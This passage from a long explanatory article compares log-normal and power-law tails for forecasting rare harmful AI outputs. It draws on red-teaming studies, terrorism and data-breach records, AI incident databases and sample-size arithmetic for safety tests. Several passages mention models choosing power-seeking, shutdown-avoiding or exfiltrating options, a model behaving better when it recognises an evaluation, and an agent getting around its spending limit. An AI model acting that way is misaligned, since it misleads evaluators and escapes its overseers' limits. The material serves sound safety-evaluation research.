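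The tail family also depends on the choice of variable. In the example above, the local tail exponent measured in p would rise from 0.43 at p = 10⁻⁸ to 1.16 at p = 10⁻³. A power law in y therefore bends downward when plotted against p on log-log axes, somewhat like a log-normal.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological hazards, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models. In most of the tests, p was the probability that a model would answer with a specific harmful sentence, which could be calculated from the model's word probabilities without sampling answers. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

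The straight line's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50) and the log-normal's by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The straight line underestimated the probability in 34% of cases and the log-normal in 72%. Underestimates matter more than overestimates to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

The large average error of 1.7 comes from many good forecasts and some very bad ones. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the straight line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, they report that 86% were within one order of magnitude.

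They also forecast other quantities and other behaviours. For misaligned actions, they wrote multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying information out of the system, and measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick the misaligned option. The prompts here were 100,000 system prompts, which are the instructions a company uses to set up a model for a particular job.

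| What they forecast | Error of the straight line (orders of magnitude) | Error of the log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence when each of n prompts gets one answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of prompts that give a key word of the sentence more than a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice on one question | 0.06 | 0.12 |
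| The same, summarised over ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned choice more likely than not | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The log-normal does worst on the two rows that forecast a share of prompts. A share is much more sensitive to the tail than a probability. With an α of 8, a curve 10% too low in y gives a share 57% too low. The log-normal came out ahead on one measure, with an average error in the probability itself of 0.06 for the summaries over ten questions, compared with 0.07 for the straight line.

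A single fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm, since the model could give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. The straight-line forecast had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when the highest value in the test set was used as the forecast. The plotted tails were roughly straight for many of the substances, but not all.

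This test had no log-normal forecast because too many prompts had produced no harmful answers. A prompt with an estimated p of zero has a score of minus infinity, which makes it impossible to fit a log-normal by the mean and standard deviation. A log-normal fit that also models the sampling, as the Poisson log-normal does, could handle the zeros.

The forecasts were also somewhat useful for planning red teaming. A developer with a fixed budget can generate many prompts with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often overall. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

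### Is it the family or the data?

The straight line uses only the ten highest scores, whereas the log-normal uses all of them. The comparison therefore changes both the family and the data, so it doesn't show that y has a power-law tail. Suppose that most prompts have similar, very low scores, while a small group of better prompts has widely spread scores. The standard deviation of all the scores would then be too small for the better group, and the log-normal baseline would underestimate the maximum even if that group were exactly log-normal.

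The results are evidence against a single log-normal for all prompts. If one log-normal described both the body and the tail, fitting it to every score would be close to the best possible method, and a line through ten points should not do better. But as with city sizes, a separate log-normal could still describe the upper end.

The errors at different sample sizes fit this reading. With 100 tested prompts, the ten highest scores are the top tenth, and the two methods nearly tied when forecasting to 10,000 prompts, with errors of 2.15 for the line and 2.10 for the log-normal. With 1,000 tested prompts, the ten highest scores are the top hundredth, and the errors were 1.29 for the line and 2.03 for the log-normal. Across all deployment sizes, ten times as much data reduced the line's error by 0.68 and the log-normal's by 0.08. An error that barely shrinks with more data is mostly bias, but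 that bias could come from the body of the distribution as easily as from the tail.

Part of the drop in underestimates from 72% to 34% comes from the fitting procedure, which builds in a safety margin whatever the shape of the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the ten-point line tends to be too high even when the tail is exactly straight. The method treats the highest tested score as less rare than it is on average, and fitting ranks to scores before inverting the line tilts it further upwards. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the highest score expected from 4.6 times that many prompts. Jones and colleagues themselves noticed overestimates that grew with the length of the forecast in their red-teaming tests.

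A fair comparison would change one thing at a time. An analyst could fit a power law and a truncated log-normal to the same highest scores by maximum likelihood, and then fit two models to all the scores, a single log-normal and a log-normal body with a power-law tail. It would also help to decide in advance how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods for direct estimates of rare probabilities.

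Ten scores would be far too few for the first of these comparisons, because the optimal test needs about 800 scores above the 99th percentile to have an 80% chance of detecting a log-normal's bend there. But the experiments produced nearly 100,000 prompts for each substance, so almost 1,000 are in the top 1%. If the prompts are independent, the existing data could probably show, for each substance, whether y has a power-law tail above the 99th percentile.

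For deployments of 50,000 prompts or more, the data allow only one split into test and deployment sets for each substance and model. Forecasts at different sizes therefore reuse many of the same prompts, so there are fewer independent forecasts than there might appear to be.

### Readily elicited is not the same as severe

These forecasts don't measure severity, since in the main tests the harmful answer for a given substance is the same sentence for every prompt. A heavy tail in y doesn't imply a heavy tail in harm. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies y by ten but produces less than 1% more harmful answers. If y had a power-law tail with α below 1, its mean would be infinite, but the average elicitation probability could not exceed 1. Repeating the forecast for increasingly harmful behaviours would take severity into account, but forecasts for the mild ones would not show how quickly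 elicitation probabilities fall as the harm gets worse.

### Later tests

Angell and colleagues criticise the use of a hand-written sentence as a stand-in for harm. They estimate the probability of any answer that an automated judge considers harmful, and use these estimates to predict the worst case among new prompts. Their test set was a random 30% of 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, and the remaining 70% played the part of the deployment. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with a probability of τ or less, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

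1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions were close, but they test neither a log-normal nor a power-law tail. The method uses the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to any value above the highest one tested. The deployment was also only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and with 25 paraphrases of each request divided at random between the two, nearly every request would have appeared in both.

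The straight-line forecast did worse in Schwarzer and Niekum's tests. They took real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 tested prompts, the forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven open-weight models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

This counts against both families. A log-normal in y bends the other way, so a line through its top scores would tend to be too high, and the fitting procedure is also biased upward. The likelier explanation is that a small test set misses a rare kind of prompt, so the line describes only the common kinds. But the test was severe, because the ten highest of 44 scores are the top 23%, which is hardly a tail, and Jones and colleagues never used fewer than 100 prompts.

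With larger test sets, forecasts can go from too low to too high. For one small model, with deployments ten times the size of the test, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that the scores have an upper limit. But at the largest size, the simulated deployment repeated prompts because it drew more than the dataset contains, so its highest score could not have kept rising even without such a limit.

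### Training the model to fit the forecast

If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare scores from the common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model rather than the forecasting method. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the test set, and measure its squared error on the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce that error.

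A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore lets a prompt's score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

They tested this on a game in which a small language model must keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a second setting, where a simulated agent had to avoid traps on a grid, the error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training for higher reward.

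The password results come from a heavily altered model, whose highest probability of leaking fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In the first runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. A gentler version of the training keeps each score near its original value and limits how much the spread of scores in the tail can narrow, since narrowing alone would reduce the error. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on WildChat, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

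With the gentler version, a developer would make the tail of y more like a power law without finding out which family it belongs to. Schwarzer and Niekum did not compare the trained tails with a log-normal, and their deployments were at most about 20 times the size of the test sets. Their forecasts also depend on the reference distribution. When they tested only the mildest family of password attacks and deployed the model against the others, the squared error before training rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training on the same mismatch reduced it by a factor of nearly 60 but required samples of the harsher attacks, which a developer facing a new kind of attack would not have.

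## Harm measured in deaths, money and people affected

Deaths, dollars and stolen records are measured on ratio scales with no practical ceiling, unlike raters' grades. Researchers have not yet settled whether deaths in terrorist attacks have a log-normal or a power-law tail, or which of the two fits records lost in data breaches.

### Deaths in terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were too deadly to fit the historical record. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, which put the deaths in New York at 2,749. They removed the New York attack and used the rest, the largest of which killed about 500 people, to estimate the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people in those 40 years.

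They fitted a power law, a log-normal and a stretched exponential to the attacks with at least 10 deaths. To allow for uncertainty in the parameters, they refitted each distribution to 10,000 random resamples of the data and averaged the probabilities. The power law had an α of about 1.4. Vuong's test did not distinguish it from the log-normal, which fitted better by only 0.28 standard errors.

In a published discussion of the paper, Reich and Porter (2013) repeated the analysis with the more flexible generalized Pareto distribution and several thresholds.

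| Tail model | Threshold (deaths) | Attacks above it | Chance of an attack with at least 2,749 deaths | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Fitted each time | Varies | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law | 10 | 853 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 | 853 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 10 | 853 | 11% | 6–17% |
| Generalized Pareto | 10 | 853 | 9% | 3–18% |
| Generalized Pareto | 50 | 102 | 1% | 0–7% |
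| Generalized Pareto | 100 | 33 | About 0 | 0–0.2% |

With the threshold at 10, the power law's estimate is less than three times the log-normal's, and both are far above 1%, the cutoff Clauset and Woodard suggest for calling an event statistically unlikely. The estimates are this close because the extrapolation is short. The chance that any one attack kills that many people is about 1 in 37,000 under the power law and 1 in 111,000 under the log-normal. The record has 13,274 attacks, so the estimates extrapolate only three to eight times beyond it. In the worked example of AI harms, estimating a one-in-a-million harm from 5,000 outputs means extrapolating 200 times beyond the data.

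The choice of threshold matters more here than the choice of distribution family. Reich and Porter doubt that 853 attacks are comparable to 11 September, and liken using them to predicting tropical storms from thunderstorms. Clauset and Woodard's rejoinder (2013) says that raising the threshold shrinks the sample, which a flexible model may overfit. They would also give the power law some priority because it was the only candidate with published mechanisms for the severity of attacks.

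The argument from mechanisms is weak, since a tiny change to a growth process can turn a log-normal into a power law. The worry about small samples is more persuasive. The near-zero estimate depends on 33 attacks, yet it has the narrowest interval in the table. A planner who relied on that estimate would have treated an event that did happen as practically impossible.

The intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in another discussion of the paper, tested the resampling method on simulated data in six set-ups. In four of them, the 90% intervals contained the true probability about 90% of the time, but in the other two they did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

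Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack this size from 2012 to 2021, which depended heavily on how many attacks there would be. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance was 46% under the power law and 19% under the log-normal. At 400 a year it was 12% and 4%, and at 10,000 a year it was 94% and 64%. A developer's forecast of the worst harm from a model also depends on how many people will use the model, as well as on the tail.

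### Records lost in data breaches

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Maillart and Sornette studied 956 data breaches, mostly in the United States, from 2000 to November 2008. They measured severity by the number of personal records lost, such as credit card or social security numbers. Above about 70,000 records, they found a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. They tested it against a stretched exponential, but not against a log-normal.

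Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, used a larger dataset and reached a different conclusion. The dataset listed 4,571 US breaches between 2005 and September 2015, 2,253 of them with a known size. They fitted more than 20 distributions to all 2,253 without a threshold, and the log-normal was the only one that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject. But breaches of more than a million records deviated from the fitted curve, and the test is weak that far into the tail.

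Edwards and colleagues say that Maillart and Sornette's power law is indistinguishable from the tail of their own log-normal, and their published figures support this. For malicious breaches, such as hacks, they fitted a log-normal with a median of 3,141 records and a σ of about 3.3. If Hill's estimator were applied to the values above 70,000 records in a large sample from that log-normal, it would return an α of about 0.57, close to Maillart and Sornette's 0.7.

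The main disagreement is over why both datasets have fewer small breaches than a power law would predict. Maillart and Sornette think that many small breaches go unrecorded, because malicious software had infected millions of home computers and each infection could be a tiny breach. Edwards and colleagues treat the shortage as part of the distribution. If Maillart and Sornette are right, under-reporting hides small breaches much as Preston's veil hides rare species, and it partly creates the log-normal's hump. The hump then can't be used to estimate σ and extrapolate to the largest breaches.

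Later data cast doubt on that extrapolation. By 2018, the breach data included a hack of three billion records. The log-normal fitted by Edwards and colleagues, combined with their estimate of about 0.2 malicious breaches a day, implies a breach of that size about once in a thousand years. One event can't rule out every log-normal, but it is strong evidence against using this one, which was fitted mostly to small breaches, to forecast the largest.

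A power law with an upper limit did no better. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, fitted one to 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each. They estimated that α had fallen from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. They put the largest possible breach at about 200 million records, one-fifteenth the size of the three-billion-record hack, and expected that limit to grow by half within five years.

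Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, compared log-normal and power-law tails directly on hacks since 2014. A log-normal cut off at the threshold and a power law with an upper limit fitted about equally well to the 167 hacks above 25,000 records, the 101 above 100,000 and the 47 above a million. A power law without a limit (α of 0.35 to 0.40) fitted significantly worse than the one with a limit. But the log-normal's log-likelihood was only one to three units higher than the unlimited power law's, and the log-normal has an extra parameter. The evidence that the tail bends downwards at the top is therefore clearer than the evidence for the shape of the bend.

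The researchers based their forecast on a compromise between the best power law and the best log-normal, with a maximum of ten billion records. The forecast had a median of 0.5 billion records hacked in the US in the second half of 2018, and a 5% chance of more than about 7 billion. They report that the total came close to the median, but they give it as 4.5 billion, which would be near the forecast's 90th percentile.

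### From records to dollars

A company or an insurer cares more about the cost of a breach than about the number of records, and converting records to cost changes the tail. If cost rises as the number of records to the power c, a log-normal stays log-normal with σ multiplied by c, and a power law stays a power law with α divided by c. According to Wheatley and colleagues, one study put c at 0.76 for moderate breaches, and another, which included larger ones, put it at 0.3. If α is 0.35 for records, it is 0.46 for dollars when c is 0.76 and 1.17 when c is 0.3. Unless there is an upper limit, the mean cost is infinite in the first case and finite in the second.

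The conversion from records to dollars is least reliable for the largest breaches. *Parametric insurance for extreme risks* (2023) checks the 0.76-power formula against later cases. The formula predicts about $79 million for a breach of a million records, against an actual cost of $39 million, and $1.5 billion for 50 million records, against $350 million. A finding about the tail therefore applies only to the unit the analyst measured.

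### AI incident records

The best-known collection of harms involving AI is the AI Incident Database, which relies on submissions from the public and experts. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as a case where an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The database records public allegations without determining whether they are true. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including uncertainty about the extent and severity of harm.

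In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model reads the reports on each incident and scores the severity of several kinds of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The scale has some numerical criteria, but the scores are grades rather than measured amounts. MIT says the model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

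Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's June 2026 data on 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and 10 scored 5. They treated the scores as ordered categories and measured how concentrated the incidents were in particular ones, so they didn't fit a tail. No published study appears to have fitted a log-normal or a power law to the deaths, losses or numbers of people harmed in AI incidents.

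Such a fit would probably be inconclusive today. Even if every incident had an exact dollar figure, the top tenth would contain about 150 incidents, but the optimal test needs about 270 exceedances to detect a log-normal's bend at the 90th percentile. Narrower categories have even fewer severe cases. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of incidents involving autonomous vehicles were negligible or minor, and only three were "Substantial".

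Publicity also affects which incidents the records contain. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias as a limitation of incident repositories and quotes the definition used by one of them, AIAAIC, which covers only events that become public. Journalists are more likely to cover a death than a small billing error, and may prefer a new kind of failure to another case of a familiar one. If coverage rises with severity, it makes the tail look heavier than it is, as a red team's search can. Journalists may also never report a harm that costs a million people a dollar each.

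Breach researchers partly avoid this problem by studying only large breaches, which are hard to hide. Every US state also now requires companies to report breaches. An analyst of AI incidents could similarly count only events above a threshold, for example at least one death or a loss of more than $1 million. The figures would have to come from court records, insurers or regulators, since press reports often lack them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests that the serious-incident reports required by the EU AI Act could be one source.

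Press coverage is easier to count, but it is a poor substitute for harm. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups news reports in many languages by the incident they describe. An analyst could fit a tail to the number of reports per incident, but that tail would describe public attention rather than the severity of harm.

### From a harmful output to a harmful event

Red-team files also differ from incident records because they contain test answers rather than harms that occurred. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm. A harmful answer in a test is at most a hazard, because the tester doesn't act on it. The same answer causes harm in the world only if someone receives it, believes or uses it, and gets past any other obstacles.

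Terrorism data already reflect efforts to prevent attacks. Clauset and Woodard point out that their database contains only attacks that took place, so their probabilities assume that those efforts continue much as before. Red-team samples don't include the effect of prevention. A developer who allows for it by multiplying the severity of test outputs by a fixed factor assumes that prevention works equally well against mild and severe harms.

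How widely an output spreads can also change the tail. Suppose the damage from an output is the harm to each person who acts on it multiplied by the number of people who do. If both factors are independent and log-normal with σ = 2, the damage is log-normal with a σ of about 2.8. The damage exceeded by one output in a million is then about 690,000 times the median, compared with 13,000 times for either factor alone. If the number of people has a power-law tail instead, so does the damage, even though the harm to each person is log-normal. In this model, whether the tail is log-normal or power-law depends on how outputs spread, which red-team data do not measure.

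One event may also involve many outputs. A fraudster may use a thousand messages that each look fairly harmless, and a single fault may lead a model to recommend the same wrong dose to every patient who asks. In both cases, the severity of one output is a poor guide to the severity of the event.

### Estimating when the family is undecided

A developer who can't tell which family is right may still have to decide whether to release a model. The simplest course is to report both estimates, as Clauset and Woodard did. In the worked example, these were $13 million and $450 million for the one-in-a-million output. If the developer could cover a loss of $1 billion, either loss would be acceptable. If it could cover only $100 million, the decision depends on which family is right, which the data haven't settled.

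Another option is to average the two survival functions. If the developer gives the power law a weight w, meaning the probability that it is the right family, the average is

S(x) = w · S_P(x) + (1 − w) · S_L(x)

where S_P is the power law's survival function and S_L the log-normal's.

| Weight on the power law | One-in-a-million damage |
|---|---|
| 0 | $13 million |
| 1% | $16 million |
| 10% | $55 million |
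| 50% | $240 million |
| 100% | $450 million |

Critics can object that the heaviest tail dominates any such average. A weight of just 10% on the power law makes the estimate four times the log-normal's. Expected harm is even more sensitive, because any weight above zero makes it infinite if the power law has an α of 1 or less and no upper limit.

A defender of averaging can reply that if there is a 10% chance that the power law is right, a $450 million loss is a real possibility and the estimate should account for it. Averaging also limits how far the developer can underestimate a risk. Because S(x) is always at least w · S_P(x), a 10% weight on the power law means that the estimated probability is at most ten times too low if the power law is true. In that case, a developer who used the log-normal alone would underestimate the chance of a $450 million loss by a factor of about 26,000.

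The reply is right about underestimates, but averaging doesn't protect against overestimates in the same way. If the log-normal is true, a 10% weight on the power law makes the estimated chance of a $450 million loss about 2,600 times too high. When the tests don't clearly favour either distribution, the choice of weight rests mostly on judgement. Clauset and Woodard chose not to average partly because the result can hide uncertainty about the tail and have intervals that are too narrow. An equally weighted average of their three estimates at the threshold of 10 would be about 20%, which doesn't show that the estimates ranged from 11% to 30%. A developer who averages should therefore also publish the weights and the separate estimates.

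Some limits on harm can be calculated without probabilities. A breach can't expose more records than the company holds, so deleting old records lowers the maximum whether the tail is log-normal or power-law. If an AI agent can spend at most $1,000 from each of 50,000 accounts, it can't lose more than $50 million of its users' money.

These limits come from how a system is built, whereas Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated their limit of 200 million records from the largest losses so far. If an agent finds a way around its spending limit, that maximum no longer applies. The limits also cover only the kind of harm they are set for, so a spending cap does not restrict what a thief could do with account details the agent leaks.

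## How many tests it takes to reach the tail

The sample sizes for the optimal test are numbers of harmful outputs, and a developer has to run many more prompts than that because most prompts produce nothing harmful. Suppose one random prompt in 1,000 gets a harmful answer. To detect a log-normal's bend above the 99th percentile of severity, the developer needs about 650 outputs above that percentile, which means collecting about 65,000 harmful outputs from about 65 million prompts.

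| Share of prompts that produce harm | Prompts needed with the threshold at the 90th percentile | At the 99th | At the 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 270,000 | 6.5 million | 120 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7 million | 65 million | 1.2 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 million | 650 million | 12 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 270 million | 6.5 billion | 120 billion |

Real harm rates cover much of this range. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's replayed conversations, measured these rates for GPT-5.4 in ordinary ChatGPT use. Per 100,000 replies, about 110 contained disallowed sexual content, 16 helped with violent wrongdoing and 5 supported extremism. At those rates, a test of severities above the 99th percentile would take roughly 59 million replies for sexual content, 410 million for violent wrongdoing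 and 1.4 billion for extremism.

A large company has that much traffic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. Grading the replies is harder. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000 conversations, which at these rates would include about 110 replies that helped with violent wrongdoing, with only about one above the 99th percentile of severity.

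The harm rate also affects what "one in a million" means. Suppose the distributions in the worked example describe only harmful outputs, and one prompt in 1,000 produces harm. The worst reply in a million is then the worst of 1,000 harmful outputs, where the log-normal and the power law differ by a factor of only 1.8. The 33-fold gap applies to the worst of a million harmful outputs, which would take a billion prompts to produce. A model that answers a billion queries a day would produce one output that extreme per day on average.

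Small samples can give misleadingly clear results. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026), a study of how far people travel, ran the optimal test on simulated log-normal data. The top 100 values passed as a power law 90% of the time, and the top 500 about half the time. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes a pilot with 2,000 prompts, where a threshold at the 95th percentile left 100 exceedances. All four of its data sets passed a goodness-of-fit check, but the study's own formula required 1,570 exceedances, or about 31,000 prompts.

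### What a result with no failures proves

A developer can make a simpler claim with much less data, namely that a model's harm rate is low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no failures should move someone's belief. The calculation compares a higher harm rate, p_u, with a lower one, p_s. If n independent prompts all get harmless answers, the likelihood ratio is

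Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The new odds of the higher rate are the prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p_u is 0.001 and p_s is 0.0005, a clean result on all of them gives a Λ₀ of 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 44%.

If the two models produce harmful outputs at rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result lowers the probability that the tested model is the more dangerous one from 50% to about 7%. At these rates, even one harmful output would favour the safer model, because the more dangerous one should have produced about five. With the lower pair of rates, one harmful output favours the more dangerous model, and is stronger evidence than a clean result is for the safer one.

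Solving the formula for n gives the number of prompts needed to reduce the odds by a chosen factor. In the table, the lower rate is assumed to be half the higher one.

| Higher harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

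Kaur derives the required factor from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the prior odds are even, the test has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100.

Kaur then audited eight test suites, which had between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If the true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no failures below 5%, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 0.1%, it needs 2,995, more than any of them has. A model with that rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time. To compare two models, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites' chances of detecting that drop ranged from 15% to 59%.

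The audit covers the suites' sample sizes, not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the suites don't measure them. XSTest's 250 safe prompts test for needless refusals, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions. The figures also assume independent prompts. If prompts come in families of 25 variants and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

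Kaur also argues that no feasible benchmark can certify very rare harms, taking 100,000 prompts as the limit. With that many prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The arithmetic is right, but the limit is a judgement about cost. OpenAI analysed 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, and with that many, this threshold falls to about 1 in 500,000.

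### Why a high success rate is not enough

The same formula works for a skilled red team if we replace the harm rates with the team's chances of success. If a campaign finds harm with probability q₁ in a dangerous model and q₀ in an acceptable one, each campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut them by the same factor when the higher harm rate is 0.1%. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, although the team is just as good at breaking dangerous models. If q₀ is also 0.9, the failure provides no evidence. These numbers are illustrative, but this is why Kaur thinks a test's ability to discriminate between the hypotheses matters more than its attack success rate.

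The argument depends on counting trials correctly. A tester who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one campaign, not 100 trials. The developer also has to estimate both q₀ and q₁. To estimate q₁, the team can attack a model known to have the dangerous capability, but the estimate will be too optimistic if the model under test recognises the evaluation and behaves better. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model the developer already knows to be acceptable.

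### Testing a rate and testing a family

A red-team sample with no harmful outputs rules out, with about 95% confidence, any harm rate that would have produced three or more on average. It can't distinguish a log-normal tail from a power-law tail, because it contains no severities to compare. If one prompt in 1,000 produces harm, the most severe 1% of harmful outputs come from one prompt in 100,000. Finding none of these in about 300,000 prompts would show, with the same confidence, that they are rarer than that. Testing whether their severities follow a log-normal or a power law requires about 650 of them, which would take about 65 million prompts.

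A developer who can run and grade 65 million prompts may not need to know whether the tail is log-normal or power-law. About 65 of the replies would be one-in-a-million cases or worse, so the developer could estimate that severity directly. A developer who only wants to show that fewer than one reply in a million does more than $1 billion of damage needs about three million prompts with no such reply. The type of tail still matters for harms too rare to appear in the sample, and a developer can reduce the range of harms the sample misses by finding ways to reach rare outputs with fewer prompts.

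### Raising the threshold in steps

RARETRAP, the method that Eshra and colleagues propose, searches for severe outputs as automated red teaming does, but keeps track of how probable they are. It uses subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the chance of rare structural failures. The probability of an extreme event is a product of larger ones:

P(extreme) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(extreme | last level)

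RARETRAP starts with 1,000 random prompts and ranks the responses by severity. The top 100 set the first threshold, so a response to a random prompt has a probability of about 0.1 of exceeding it. The method then makes small random changes to the prompts behind those 100 responses, and keeps a change only if the new response also exceeds the threshold. After 900 new responses, it has 1,000 above the first threshold, and the top 100 of these set the second. A second acceptance rule keeps the prompts in proportion to their original probabilities.

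In one run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, severity was the length of the response in tokens, and the target was 20,000. The successive thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last set reached the target. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The run used 3,700 responses, and direct sampling with the same number would have found about one that reached the target.

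The thresholds also trace part of the survival function. The local tail exponent is about 3.4 between the first two thresholds, 1.5 between the next two, and 1.2 from there to 20,000 tokens. A log-normal's exponent rises along the tail and a power law's stays constant, so neither fits this whole range well. More likely, most responses end normally while a small group runs much longer. A power law drawn through the first two thresholds would have put the chance of reaching 20,000 tokens at about 2 in a million, which is 150 times too low, and a log-normal through the same points would have put it lower still. These figures come from a single run, but the change in slope is large.

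Eshra and colleagues measured runaway length and degenerate repetition, scored by how few of a response's two-, three- and four-token sequences were distinct. They tested both on 10 open-weight models, and only length on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The method reached its target in all 42 set-ups across the 12 models, usually within 3,000 responses. When the open-weight models were given the same prompt distribution, the chance of a response of 20,000 tokens or more ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning, where all 200 responses were that long. For GPT-5.4 the chance was 1.3%. In nearly all those cases, hidden reasoning used up the whole budget, so the user would have seen no answer.

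Estimating a probability ten times smaller takes about 900 more responses, so a one-in-a-million estimate would take about 5,500. No run estimated a probability that small, and the smallest estimate was about 2 in 10,000. In four set-ups, the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling, and Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range of those checks.

Going further requires a severity measure that rises gradually and has no ceiling. If many outputs share the same grade, the method can't pick out the top tenth, and if they all have the top grade, it can't set a higher threshold. The method also works best when the worst failures come from prompts similar to those behind milder ones. If a model is dangerous only after one unusual phrase, and similar phrases give no hint of it, the search will probably miss it. The 1,000 responses in a set are related to one another, so a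 developer couldn't simply apply the optimal test to them, because it assumes independent observations.

### Importance sampling

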